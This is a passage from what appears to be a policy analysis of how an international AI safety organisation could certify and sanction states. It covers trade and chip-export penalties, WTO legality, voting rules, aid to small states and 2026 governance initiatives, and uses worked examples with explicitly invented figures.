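Trager and colleagues focus on limiting imports and exports. Such limits would be a harsh first response to a state that simply lacked inspectors, so a working regime would probably also need milder measures, like those used in aviation and finance.

| Penalty | What other countries do | Who feels it first |
|---|---|---|
| Published finding | Read the audit result and draw their own conclusions | The government |
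| Deadline with help | Send experts and set a date for another audit | The regulator |
| Extra checks | Test the state's AI products before allowing their sale | Exporters, through delay and cost |
| Import limits | Refuse some or all AI products from the state | Exporters and their foreign customers |
| Export limits | Refuse to sell the state chips or access to models | Developers and data centres in the state |

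Publishing a finding takes few resources, but it would probably have less effect in AI than in finance, because a company choosing an AI supplier does not face fines comparable to those that worry banks.

A deadline combined with outside help suits a government that wants to comply but lacks the staff. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore provided free courses. ICAO later reported that the country had resolved its Significant Safety Concern. AI experts would be harder to find for such work, because developers can pay them more than governments do.

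A state that fails to meet the standards might also keep its market access by letting the IAIO, or a country with a leading AI industry, monitor its companies directly. Trager and colleagues expect this to be controversial, since it would extend one country's rules into another. It could also make IAIO certification less attractive, because certified states might still have to admit foreign monitors.

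Export limits are more severe than import limits because they take away a state's means of building AI, and they can hurt even a state that sells no AI abroad. But chips already in the country would keep working, so the damage would build up slowly.

Exporting countries already coordinate limits of this kind for missiles and for nuclear, chemical and biological materials. They share information about risky buyers and follow a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer refused by one country from getting the same goods from another. Some of the goods they control, such as ordinary chemical equipment, have as many harmless uses as AI chips.

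### Making enforcement a condition of certification

When a state fails its audit, every member benefits if one of them penalises it, but the country that does so loses a supplier, annoys its own businesses and may face retaliation. Each member would therefore prefer the others to act. This free-rider problem is a common reason international rules go unenforced.

Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement part of the standard. After some lead time, a state could be certified only if its law restricted AI trade with uncertified states. A certified state that kept buying from an uncertified one would risk losing its certificate.

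Suppose that barring AI products from a state that fails the standards would cost a small member $0.2 billion a year, and that its access to the other members' markets is worth $1 billion. The member would save $0.2 billion by doing nothing, but if its market access depended on enforcing the ban, doing nothing would put the $1 billion at risk. The ban would also already be in the member's law and would apply as soon as the IAIO withdrew the failing state's certificate. Governments that wanted leniency would have to act together to change the international rules, and the difficulty of doing so would now favour enforcement.

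Political pressure would remain, because members that could no longer quietly ignore a ban would have more reason to fight the audit finding that triggers it. The body that withdraws certificates would therefore need more independence than if its findings were only advisory.

The device also depends heavily on the largest markets. Suppose that access to the other members' markets is worth $1 billion to the small member, and that one large state accounting for $0.7 billion of this leaves. Access to the remaining members is worth only $0.3 billion. If the large state also loses its certificate, the small member's own law requires it to ban AI products that its businesses use every day. If that would cost $2 billion a year, the small member will probably leave too, or demand an exception. Its departure makes membership less valuable to everyone else, and the next government faces a similar choice.

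Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade. If the agreement survived at all, it might shrink to a weaker version that only asks states to put penalties in their trade laws. The stronger version would also take more political will to launch, though leaders could honestly tell voters that it was a serious attempt to solve the problem. Trager and colleagues report that similar requirements have worked well in parts of maritime regulation, but shipping depends much less on any one or two countries than frontier AI does on the United States and China.

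### Whether compliance pays for State A

Suppose State A has good laws but failed its audit on supervision, and its government must decide whether to pay for better inspectors. The figures here are invented. State A exports $10 billion of AI services a year, and proper supervision would cost $0.3 billion a year. Countries in the regime buy 40% of its exports. If it does nothing, there is a 50% chance that they will exclude it for a year.

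Expected loss = exports × participating share × chance of exclusion

$10 billion × 0.4 × 0.5 = $2 billion

State A would spend $0.3 billion on compliance to avoid an expected loss of $2 billion, so complying would save it money. It would break even if participating countries bought only 6% of its exports ($10 billion × 0.06 × 0.5 = $0.3 billion), so a fairly small group of importers could be enough to make compliance worthwhile.

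The result changes if weak rules are worth more to the state, for instance because they attract developers from stricter countries. If State A gained a total of $5 billion a year from weak rules, the expected loss would equal that gain only if every foreign market took part. The table gives the share of exports that participating markets would have to buy for compliance to break even.

| Yearly gain from weak rules | 25% chance of exclusion | 50% chance | 90% chance |
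|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| $1 billion | 40% | 20% | 11% |
| $2 billion | 80% | 40% | 22% |
| $5 billion | Impossible | 100% | 56% |

A smaller group of markets can have as much influence as a larger one if it is more likely to carry out its threat of exclusion. Markets that bought 56% of State A's exports and had a 90% chance of excluding it would have as much influence as all its export markets would with a 50% chance.

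This calculation omits several factors, some of which make compliance less attractive. Exporters would lose less income than sales. If they keep 20% of their revenue as profit and their staff can find other work, the expected loss falls from $2 billion to $0.4 billion. State A could also pay for inspectors and still fail, because auditors make mistakes. If paying for inspectors cut the chance of exclusion from 50% to 20%, State A would avoid only $1.2 billion in expected lost sales. With both corrections, it would spend $0.3 billion to save $0.24 billion, and a government that considered only money would keep its weak supervision. Exporters might also replace some of the lost sales in countries outside the regime.

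The calculation also omits factors that make compliance more attractive. Exclusion could last several years, and customers who had found other suppliers might not come back, much as investment only partly returns after FATF takes a country off its grey list. A ban on chip exports could hurt AI companies that sell only at home. The calculation also leaves out the value of preventing accidents, which is the standard's purpose.

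The calculation also treats State A as a single decision-maker. In practice, the finance ministry pays for the inspectors and the exporters bear the loss, so the exporters would have to persuade the ministry to spend the money. They might find it easier to lobby for a pass than for a stricter regulator.

### Products, services and downloads

To enforce an import ban, officials must know which products contain AI from the excluded state. Trager and colleagues propose that importing countries require any AI used in developing a product to have been trained in a certified jurisdiction. They describe chain-of-custody auditing, which tracks an item through its whole supply chain and is common for goods such as sustainable timber.

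The use of an AI model is harder to track than timber because a model can help design a product without leaving any trace in it. Suppose engineers at a carmaker in a certified country use State A's model to write some of the braking software. The rule, read literally, would bar the car from every participating market, but nobody outside the company would know that it applied.

A more practical rule would cover only AI that customers use directly, and would require sellers to declare which model a service runs on and where the developer trained it. A company could still evade this rule by doing most of the training in State A and finishing it in a certified country. It could also train a new model on the answers of State A's model, which transfers some of the original's abilities without moving any files.

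Online services don't pass through customs, but a government could still stop its own companies and public bodies from paying for State A's services. These customers probably account for much of the revenue at stake. Individuals who disguise their location would be harder to stop, but they would contribute less to the exporters' income.

A trade ban would have the least effect on models that anyone can download. A company in a participating country could already have a copy when the ban began and run it on its own computers without importing anything. A developer that gives its model away also has no export income from it to lose. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports that Chinese developers worry that Washington may restrict or ban downloadable Chinese models. Such a ban might keep the models out of large American companies, but copies would remain available.

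Limits on exporting models have similar problems. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation issued in January 2025, included limits on exporting model weights. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The government can still act against a particular company, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. That worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled.

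### What American chip controls can do

Chips are easier to control than models because they are physical objects made by a few suppliers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting time on chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

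For years it was unclear whether US law covered renting chips remotely. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access because many people saw a gap in the powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that addresses renting by restricting which data centres may receive the chips. BIS also claimed that a 2023 rule already covered much of this renting, which surprised many of the companies involved.

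Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. According to the National Law Review, 758 H100 chips would exceed it.

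A Chinese company that rented 757 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about five months, so the limit still allows serious projects. The data centre would need at least twice as much computing power as the company used, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security reads its 2023 rule as also requiring a licence where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power.

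The rule makes suppliers do much of the policing. They must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting the work. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers a company from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese customer, and that it applies to foreign-made products containing American chips.

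An agreement on AI safety could use many of the same enforcement methods, but it could also share their weaknesses. As written, the rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, and it depends on honest paperwork about who controls a company. Chips are also hard to track after a sale, as the case of Megaspeed illustrates. The Singapore-based company, which has data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and denies diverting any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

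The part of the rule most like jurisdictional certification applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which now need American licences for advanced chips because BIS thinks buyers there are too likely to pass them on. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with American enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). If a government tolerates evasion, the department may also restrict imports and blacklist companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

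A state's access to AI chips already depends partly on how well it supervises companies in its territory. But the United States alone sets the criteria and decides who meets them. Their purpose is to keep chips from its rivals, so a country could supervise AI safety very well and still need a licence for every shipment. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files monthly reports.

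The pressure may still improve oversight. Around the time the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia may have had other reasons, but an international auditor would want that information.

American policy has also changed too often to be a dependable basis for an international regime. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted the world into three tiers. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the top tier held the United States and 18 partners, and the bottom tier held Macau and the countries under arms embargoes. Every other country had a quota. Four months after issuing the rule, the government announced that it would not enforce it. A state that had hired inspectors to earn better access to chips would have gained little from doing so.

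### Pax Silica and who holds the leverage

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries launched in December 2025 to strengthen supply chains for AI and other technology. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow the next week, Anews reported.

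The declaration, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines "sensitive technologies" as the goods, software and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or misuse could threaten the signatories' security. "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, power supplies and networks those supply chains rely on. The signatories call protecting both "a shared endeavor" and agree to set up working groups, with five proposed topics ranging from supply-chain security to the use of AI in industry. The declaration contains no AI safety standard or penalties, and it doesn't assign anyone to audit members.

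Pax Silica's members may be well placed to start a regime of conditional market access, since they include major customers for AI and important suppliers to the chip industry. But the group leans against strict regulation. One of its proposed working groups is about "pro-innovation policy frameworks", and when India joined in February 2026, the announcement in News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) presented the partnership as an answer to "restrictive, fear-based regulatory regimes". The group seems more likely to agree on common rules against smuggling than on licences for frontier developers.

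Membership doesn't guarantee access to chips either. Singapore signed the declaration one day before BIS announced that Singapore would need licences. Holland & Knight point out that the same rule restricts shipments to the United Arab Emirates, and that some Israeli chip designers face immediate disruption. The US government evidently wants to keep control over its partners as well as its rivals.

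The United States has so much leverage because its export rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Other countries hold important parts of the supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors but did not sign the declaration, and the most advanced chip factories rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML. These governments could block a chip embargo by refusing to cooperate, but they would struggle to run one that the United States opposed.

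Large importers have a different kind of leverage because exporters want to keep selling to them. When the EU adopted its data protection law in 2016, companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft changed their privacy policies to keep their European customers. Trager and colleagues cite the law's influence on companies and on regulation in at least 120 countries. The EU could probably put similar pressure on a medium-sized AI exporter like State A without US help. It would have much less leverage over a state that wanted chips but had no AI to sell.

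### States that could ignore the penalties

The United States might fail an audit because it has no federal regulator for frontier AI. Excluding it would require other countries to give up many of the world's best models, and perhaps the cloud services they run on. They would also risk retaliation from the country that controls their supply of chips. Few governments would follow through on exclusion under these conditions. If American officials see no chance of being excluded, they will expect no loss from failing the audit, however many countries have promised to take part.

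The threat of losing access to advanced chips gives China little reason to comply with international AI standards, because other countries have already imposed some of the penalties. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes it will refuse licences to export the most advanced chips to China, although the United States has allowed limited sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Trager and colleagues expect that exporting countries would require certification but could still refuse to sell chips for other reasons. China could therefore pass every audit and still not get the chips.

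China could also manage better than most countries without foreign chips and customers. If the Institute for Progress is right about remote access, China would keep about three-quarters of its computing capacity even if the new American rule ended all renting abroad. The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their chip designs made in foreign factories, but it has much less effect on what Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers. Chinese AI developers also have a very large home market. If a country's AI companies earned $90 billion at home and $10 billion abroad, losing 40% of foreign sales would cost them only 4% of their revenue.

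Conditional market access would therefore work best on states like State A, which depend on foreign customers and have no special leverage over them. That would be of some value, because many such states will probably have developers able to build dangerous models as training gets cheaper. It would have the least effect on the two countries where most frontier developers are now.

### Whether trade law would allow it

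Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally have to treat similar products from all other members alike. An IAIO member that bought AI services from one country and banned the same services from State A would need a legal justification. Trager and colleagues think one is available, though they accept that whether trade law applies to AI at all is debatable. They assume it does because WTO judges have applied old agreements to new technologies before.

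One possible defence is the exception for measures necessary to protect life or health, which appears in the agreements on both goods and services. A country can use it only if the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Another possible defence is the security exception, which lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests".

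WTO panels have given governments less freedom to decide for themselves than those words seem to allow. In 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that it could review whether the exception's conditions were met, such as whether the action was taken in a time of war or other emergency in international relations. In December 2022, panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium fell under this exception, because they found no such emergency. A shortage of AI inspectors in State A would be even harder to describe as an emergency of this kind. The exception would fit better if members had evidence that a hostile government was about to misuse a particular model.

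Trager and colleagues also rely on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which allows technical requirements for purposes such as safety and national security and encourages countries to base them on international standards. They suggest that the IAIO could write those standards. However, the agreement covers goods and State A sells services, so this would be of limited help. In a 2012 case about labels on tinned tuna, WTO judges also held that an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members on equal terms. If a few allies founded the IAIO and chose who could join, its standards might not qualify.

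A ban on State A's services would also penalise them for how its government supervises developers, even if the services were safe. Trager and colleagues say the exceptions can "arguably" apply to how something is produced, and a later ruling gives this view some support. In 2024 a WTO panel accepted that the EU could restrict biofuel made from palm oil because growing more oil palms can lead to forest clearing. But the panel criticised how the EU had applied the rule, including its failure to review its data in time and how it let producers prove that their oil was low-risk. An AI ban based on a five-year-old audit, with no quick way to get a new one, might fail for similar reasons.

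To rely on the life and health exception, members would have to pass a "necessity test" with four parts:

1. How important is the interest that the measure protects?
2. How much does the measure contribute to protecting it?
3. How far does the measure restrict trade?
4. Is a less restrictive alternative reasonably available?

The paper expresses confidence about the first part, which is reasonable because few public interests matter more than preventing mass deaths. According to the paper, the rest would depend on how the controls were designed, but controls based on an agreed standard would probably pass if they reduced the risks effectively.

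Members might struggle to show that a ban on State A's services was effective. The ban would keep some unsafe products out of their markets, but it would do nothing directly about the theft of a model from one of State A's developers, and any improvement in supervision would depend on State A's response. A ban on every AI service would also be very restrictive, because it would block products such as accounting programs that pose little danger to life. State A could argue that members should instead test its frontier models themselves and admit those that pass.

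Members could defend the ban more easily if they had already tried the milder penalties. They could point to a missed deadline, an offer of help that State A declined, and extra checks that found serious problems. They could also limit the ban to frontier models and lift it as soon as State A passed another audit. A narrower ban would be easier to defend, but it would do less economic harm to State A and so be a weaker deterrent.

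In a 2005 WTO case, which the paper cites for the necessity test, Antigua and Barbuda complained that the United States had banned another online service, foreign gambling websites. The judges accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals, but the United States still lost because it had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic betting on horse races equally. Arbitrators later allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, a trivial amount for the United States.

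State A could similarly argue that a ban on its services was arbitrary discrimination if members kept buying from American companies after the United States had failed the same audit. State A might still gain little from winning. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing, as the United States did over its steel tariffs in January 2023. The EU, China and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not, so a ruling against it would be the hardest to enforce.

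## Bringing states in and governing the body

An international body can audit only the states that let it in. Its founders could start with a few governments that trust each other and add more later, or invite every country from the beginning and accept slower negotiations.

### A small group or every country

A small group can move faster because each government has fewer others to persuade. It can also demand more of its members, since it doesn't have to weaken the standard to keep reluctant governments in. A regulator would probably also trust auditors from close allies more, and show them its files on developers' security long before it showed those files to a team drawn from 193 countries.

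Frontier AI looks well suited to governance by a small group of states, because two countries have most of the computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement between those two governments would cover most of this computing power, but they distrust each other. All other countries together have about 10%, so a group of friendly middle powers could start quickly but would supervise little frontier development.

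Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has argued for a small group that includes rivals. He urged the United States, China and France to work with Canada on regulating AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that he has also talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities that Carney used to chair.

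The arguments for inviting every state are legitimacy and coverage. Officials have little reason to enforce a standard that a group of foreign states wrote without them, and developers could move to countries outside the group. A closed group's standards might also not count as international under WTO rules.

However, broad agreements tend to be vague. In February 2025, 58 countries, including China and India, signed a statement in Paris calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). Those three terms are too vague to audit a state against, and the United States and the United Kingdom still did not sign the statement.

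Another way to keep negotiations manageable is to invite everyone but limit the subject. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a security-policy centre in Geneva, proposes this for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI systems that their operators can't control. States would focus mainly on models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, test them before release, and require companies to report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

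The piece claims that nobody disputes these four risks, but it also calls loss of control the most debated of them, and American bills mostly leave out manipulation. Governments that fear the same disaster may still refuse to let foreigners audit how they prevent it. But a short list would make the standard easier to write, and an auditor could ask much more probing questions about four dangers than about "ethical" AI.

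### How aviation and finance brought states in

ICAO began with a large but not universal conference. In November 1944 the US government brought together 52 governments in Chicago, and in about five weeks they agreed on the convention that created the organisation. The US did not invite Germany or Japan, with which it was at war, and the Soviet Union stayed away and did not join ICAO until 1970.

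The governments in Chicago could not agree on who could fly which commercial routes, because the United States wanted open competition and Britain wanted limits. The governments left most routes to deals between pairs of countries and concentrated on common technical rules. AI negotiators could likewise agree on oversight and leave chip sales to separate deals, but they would then give up withholding chips as one of their main penalties.

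ICAO also made membership easy to accept. A state that can't meet one of its standards can notify the organisation of the difference and remain a member. This option helps explain how ICAO reached 193 members, but it would be a poor basis for a regime that restricts trade with states that fall below a minimum standard.

FATF started much smaller, with 16 members, when the G7 created it in 1989. Its members published the original 40 Recommendations in April 1990 and were evaluating each other within a few years, whereas ICAO's audit programme began 55 years after the Chicago conference. Regional bodies then applied the same Recommendations to countries outside FATF. FATF still has only 40 members, so about four in five of the jurisdictions under evaluation have no seat of their own in the body that writes the rules.

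FATF also used pressure to spread its rules. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, none of them members. Russia was on the list, came off it in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003. Listing a country and later offering it membership can evidently work, but the founders could do this because they controlled most of the financial centres that other countries needed.

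These histories seem to favour starting small, though the comparison isn't quite fair. Governments in 1944 were unlikely to accept foreign audits of any kind, and by 1989 the idea was much less strange. Governments may also agree more easily to rules against money launderers than to rules that restrict their countries' most valuable companies.

### The Hiroshima Process as another FATF

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process could grow in the same way. The G7 launched it in May 2023 and published principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers that October. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, proposes making the process global by copying how FATF expanded. Shankar writes for the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit with corporate members.

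Each country has a financial intelligence unit, which receives reports of suspicious payments and passes them to investigators. Shankar thinks cooperation between these units gives FATF's rules their force, and that national AI safety institutes could do the same for AI. Regional organisations would adapt the global standards to local risks, which may differ between, say, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Countries on an AI counterpart to FATF's lists might face limits on their access to advanced AI or to the cloud services that run it, but Shankar thinks the G7 would first have to align its own policies much more closely.

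AI safety institutes differ from financial intelligence units in how they get information, which weakens the comparison between them. Banks must report suspicious transactions by law, whereas the institutes mostly test models that companies choose to share. To play the same role, an institute would need a legal right to information or a close link to a regulator that has one.

Shankar also notes that China is outside the Hiroshima Process and that FATF has been criticized for having too many requirements and reacting slowly to new crimes. The G7 also seems to have lost interest. Its members updated a reporting framework for companies in May 2026, but according to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' texts from the June summit in France did not mention the Hiroshima Process. FATF grew because its founders kept pushing it, and the G7 would have to do the same for the Hiroshima Process while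 its largest member resists international regulation of AI.

### Three legal forms for the body

The founders would also have to choose what kind of organisation to create.

| Form | Example | Who gains | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN agency | ICAO, IMO | States without frontier developers, which get an equal vote in the assembly | The US government, and companies worried about secrets |
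| Independent organisation | FATF | The founders, who choose the members and the rules | States outside it |
| Public-private partnership | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Companies, which get a formal say | States and campaigners who fear that companies will write their own rules |

President Trump has already objected to UN control. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI, Karadeglija reports. A UN agency could exist without the United States, but it would have no access to the country with most of the computing power.

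An independent body would be easier to start and could join the UN system later, as ICAO did. Governments agreed on ICAO's convention before the UN existed. How other countries saw the new body would depend largely on whether its founders published fair conditions for joining. If a founder could keep out a country it disliked even when that country met every requirement, others would see the body as an alliance and might set up their own.

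A partnership with companies could provide expertise and money, because they have more of both than most regulators. But it would also give companies a vote on the standard their own supervisors must apply. Consulting them without giving them votes would keep most of the expertise, though companies that fund the body would expect some influence in return.

### Seats and votes

The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves some seats on its 35-member board for the states with the most at stake. The outgoing board designates 13 members, mainly for being the most advanced in nuclear technology, and a conference of all member states elects the other 22.

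Reserved seats on an AI board would give the United States and China a reason to join and bring in officials who understand frontier models. Other states could object that the countries most in need of supervision would have permanent influence over the supervisor. The founders would also need a way to measure which countries are most advanced in AI. The first two seats would be easy to assign, but the next few could go to different countries depending on whether the test counted computing power, published models or share of the chip supply chain.

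Voting rules matter even more. Suppose a body has 50 member states, and 75% of computing power is in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. The body could give each state one vote or weight votes by computing power.

| Voting rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, two-thirds needed | Any 34 members | Nobody |
| Votes by computing power, two-thirds needed | The United States alone | The United States |
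| Votes by computing power, 86% needed | The United States and China together | The United States or China |
| More than half of the members and of the computing power | The United States and any 25 others | The United States |
| Consensus | All 50 members | Any member |

The United States would probably reject equal votes, since 34 countries with no frontier developers could set rules for its companies. Weighted votes with a low threshold would let the United States govern the body by itself. Raising the threshold to 86% would satisfy China, but the two countries could then write a standard for everyone else. Requiring a majority of both members and computing power looks fairer to the smaller states, but China could not block a decision, so it might stay out. Consensus protects everybody but lets one government stop any change.

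The main ship-safety convention limits such delays by letting most amendments take effect automatically unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. An AI body could update its computing thresholds in the same way, so that a government opposed to an update would have to object openly instead of doing nothing. If objections were weighted by computing power instead of tonnage, however, the United States could block any update by itself.

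For certificates, the body could instead adopt each audit's findings unless every member agrees to reject them. WTO members treat panel rulings this way when nobody appeals, so a ruling stands unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Under this rule, a state with weak oversight could not save its certificate by persuading a few allies to vote for it. Powerful states would object most, because they are best at winning such favours. A wrong audit would also be very hard to overturn, so the audited state would need a right to a quick second one.

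### Help for states with little capacity

Many governments would fail an audit because they lack specialists. Training officials would help, but a country with one data centre may never need a full AI regulator. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that the IAIO monitor firms on behalf of states that request it.

The state would still need a law that admits the IAIO's inspectors and lets them demand documents. The inspectors could then visit developers and data centres and report what they found. A national official would have to understand the report well enough to decide whether to impose a fine or stop a project.

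Small states could save a lot of money by sharing inspectors. As an invented example, if a competent regulator needed at least 20 specialists however small the country, twelve countries with separate regulators would need 240. One shared team of 40 might be enough for all twelve. Small states share an aviation authority for much the same reason.

The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because the IAIO would certify a country based partly on its own inspections. It might hesitate to admit that its staff had missed an unlicensed training run. A regional organisation could do the monitoring instead, with the IAIO auditing its work, but a failure by that organisation would then affect all its members at once, as happened to the Caribbean states in the FAA's ratings.

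### What states without frontier developers would want

Help with inspections mostly serves other countries' safety, so the governments receiving it would probably ask for other help too. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that in these submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A body that offered only audits would therefore appeal less to governments than to the people advising them.

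Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and are entitled to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty could similarly offer certified states computing power, access to models and training for their officials. The citizens of states without frontier developers use models that other countries supervise, so these states would also want prompt warnings about incidents and a right to compensation when those models cause harm.

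China has started making such offers. In July 2026 President Xi announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The United States has much more computing power to offer but seems less willing to place it abroad. In November Trump said that his government would not let American companies build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Several partners in Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, already want reassurance that they will keep access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues.

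A promise of access would conflict with the safety standard if it meant sending chips to states that couldn't yet supervise their use. Members could release chips in stages as a state passed each part of its audit. The state would hire inspectors years before it received the full benefit, so it would probably want a treaty rather than another export rule like the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Where governments stand

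Governments launched several initiatives in 2026, but none creates a compliance-based rule. Apart from the Council of Europe convention, which is not yet in force, the nearest candidates are these:

| Initiative | Does it bind states to oversee AI? | Does it set a standard? | Does it provide for audits of states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI safety and security | No | It promises a common framework for evaluating models | No, only some independent testing of companies' models |
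| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No |
| Finnish-Norwegian call at the UN | No | It asks states to explore a body that could | It asks for "verification" but does not define it |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No such duty announced | Not yet | None announced |
| US-China dialogue | No such duty announced | Trump has promised "joint guardrails" without details | None announced |

### The Paris Call

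On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France held an online meeting of governments and AI companies. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting declaration, as did the heads of ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), which takes this list from the Canadian prime minister's office, adds four nonprofit organisations. Global News also names Japan as an endorser, but that list does not include it.

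The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to hold everyone in the AI industry accountable, and to share information and early warnings. BetaKit reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. A public repository would hold non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format. If companies reported honestly, an auditor could see which developers had tested for a danger and ask regulators what they did about those that hadn't.

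Enforcement is the obvious gap. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that France's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up.

Only two of the ten companies that signed, Cohere and Mistral, are based in a country whose government is on the Canadian list. The United States and China didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta. If OpenAI broke its promise, France could act in its own market, but the United States, which is best placed to inspect OpenAI, has promised nothing. Japan's prime minister, who took part in the meeting, stressed that states might choose different ways to monitor models, which suggests that even sympathetic governments may resist a uniform standard.

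### The UN

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue so that all 193 member states could discuss AI. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with an agenda covering opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that. The UN's scientific panel reports to the Dialogue but makes no policy recommendations, because its co-chairs think these would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue gives smaller states a voice, but it has no standard to discuss and no staff to carry out audits.

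Finland and Norway want the UN to go further. On 21 September their leaders launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asks companies to accept mandatory testing and UN members to explore a new institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI systems passed certain capability levels. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders support the call, including those of Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

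Singapore's prime minister said he signed the call because the risks cross borders and safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The call comes closer than the Paris declaration to asking for a body like the IAIO. But "verification" could mean testing models, counting chips or auditing regulators, and the states that signed may disagree about which of these it means.

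Two days later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier AI can do, and Dario Amodei proposed systems that would let states assess those capabilities. Amodei also suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The US government would find it harder to argue that its industry opposes international rules when two leading American developers are asking for them.

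### China's organisation

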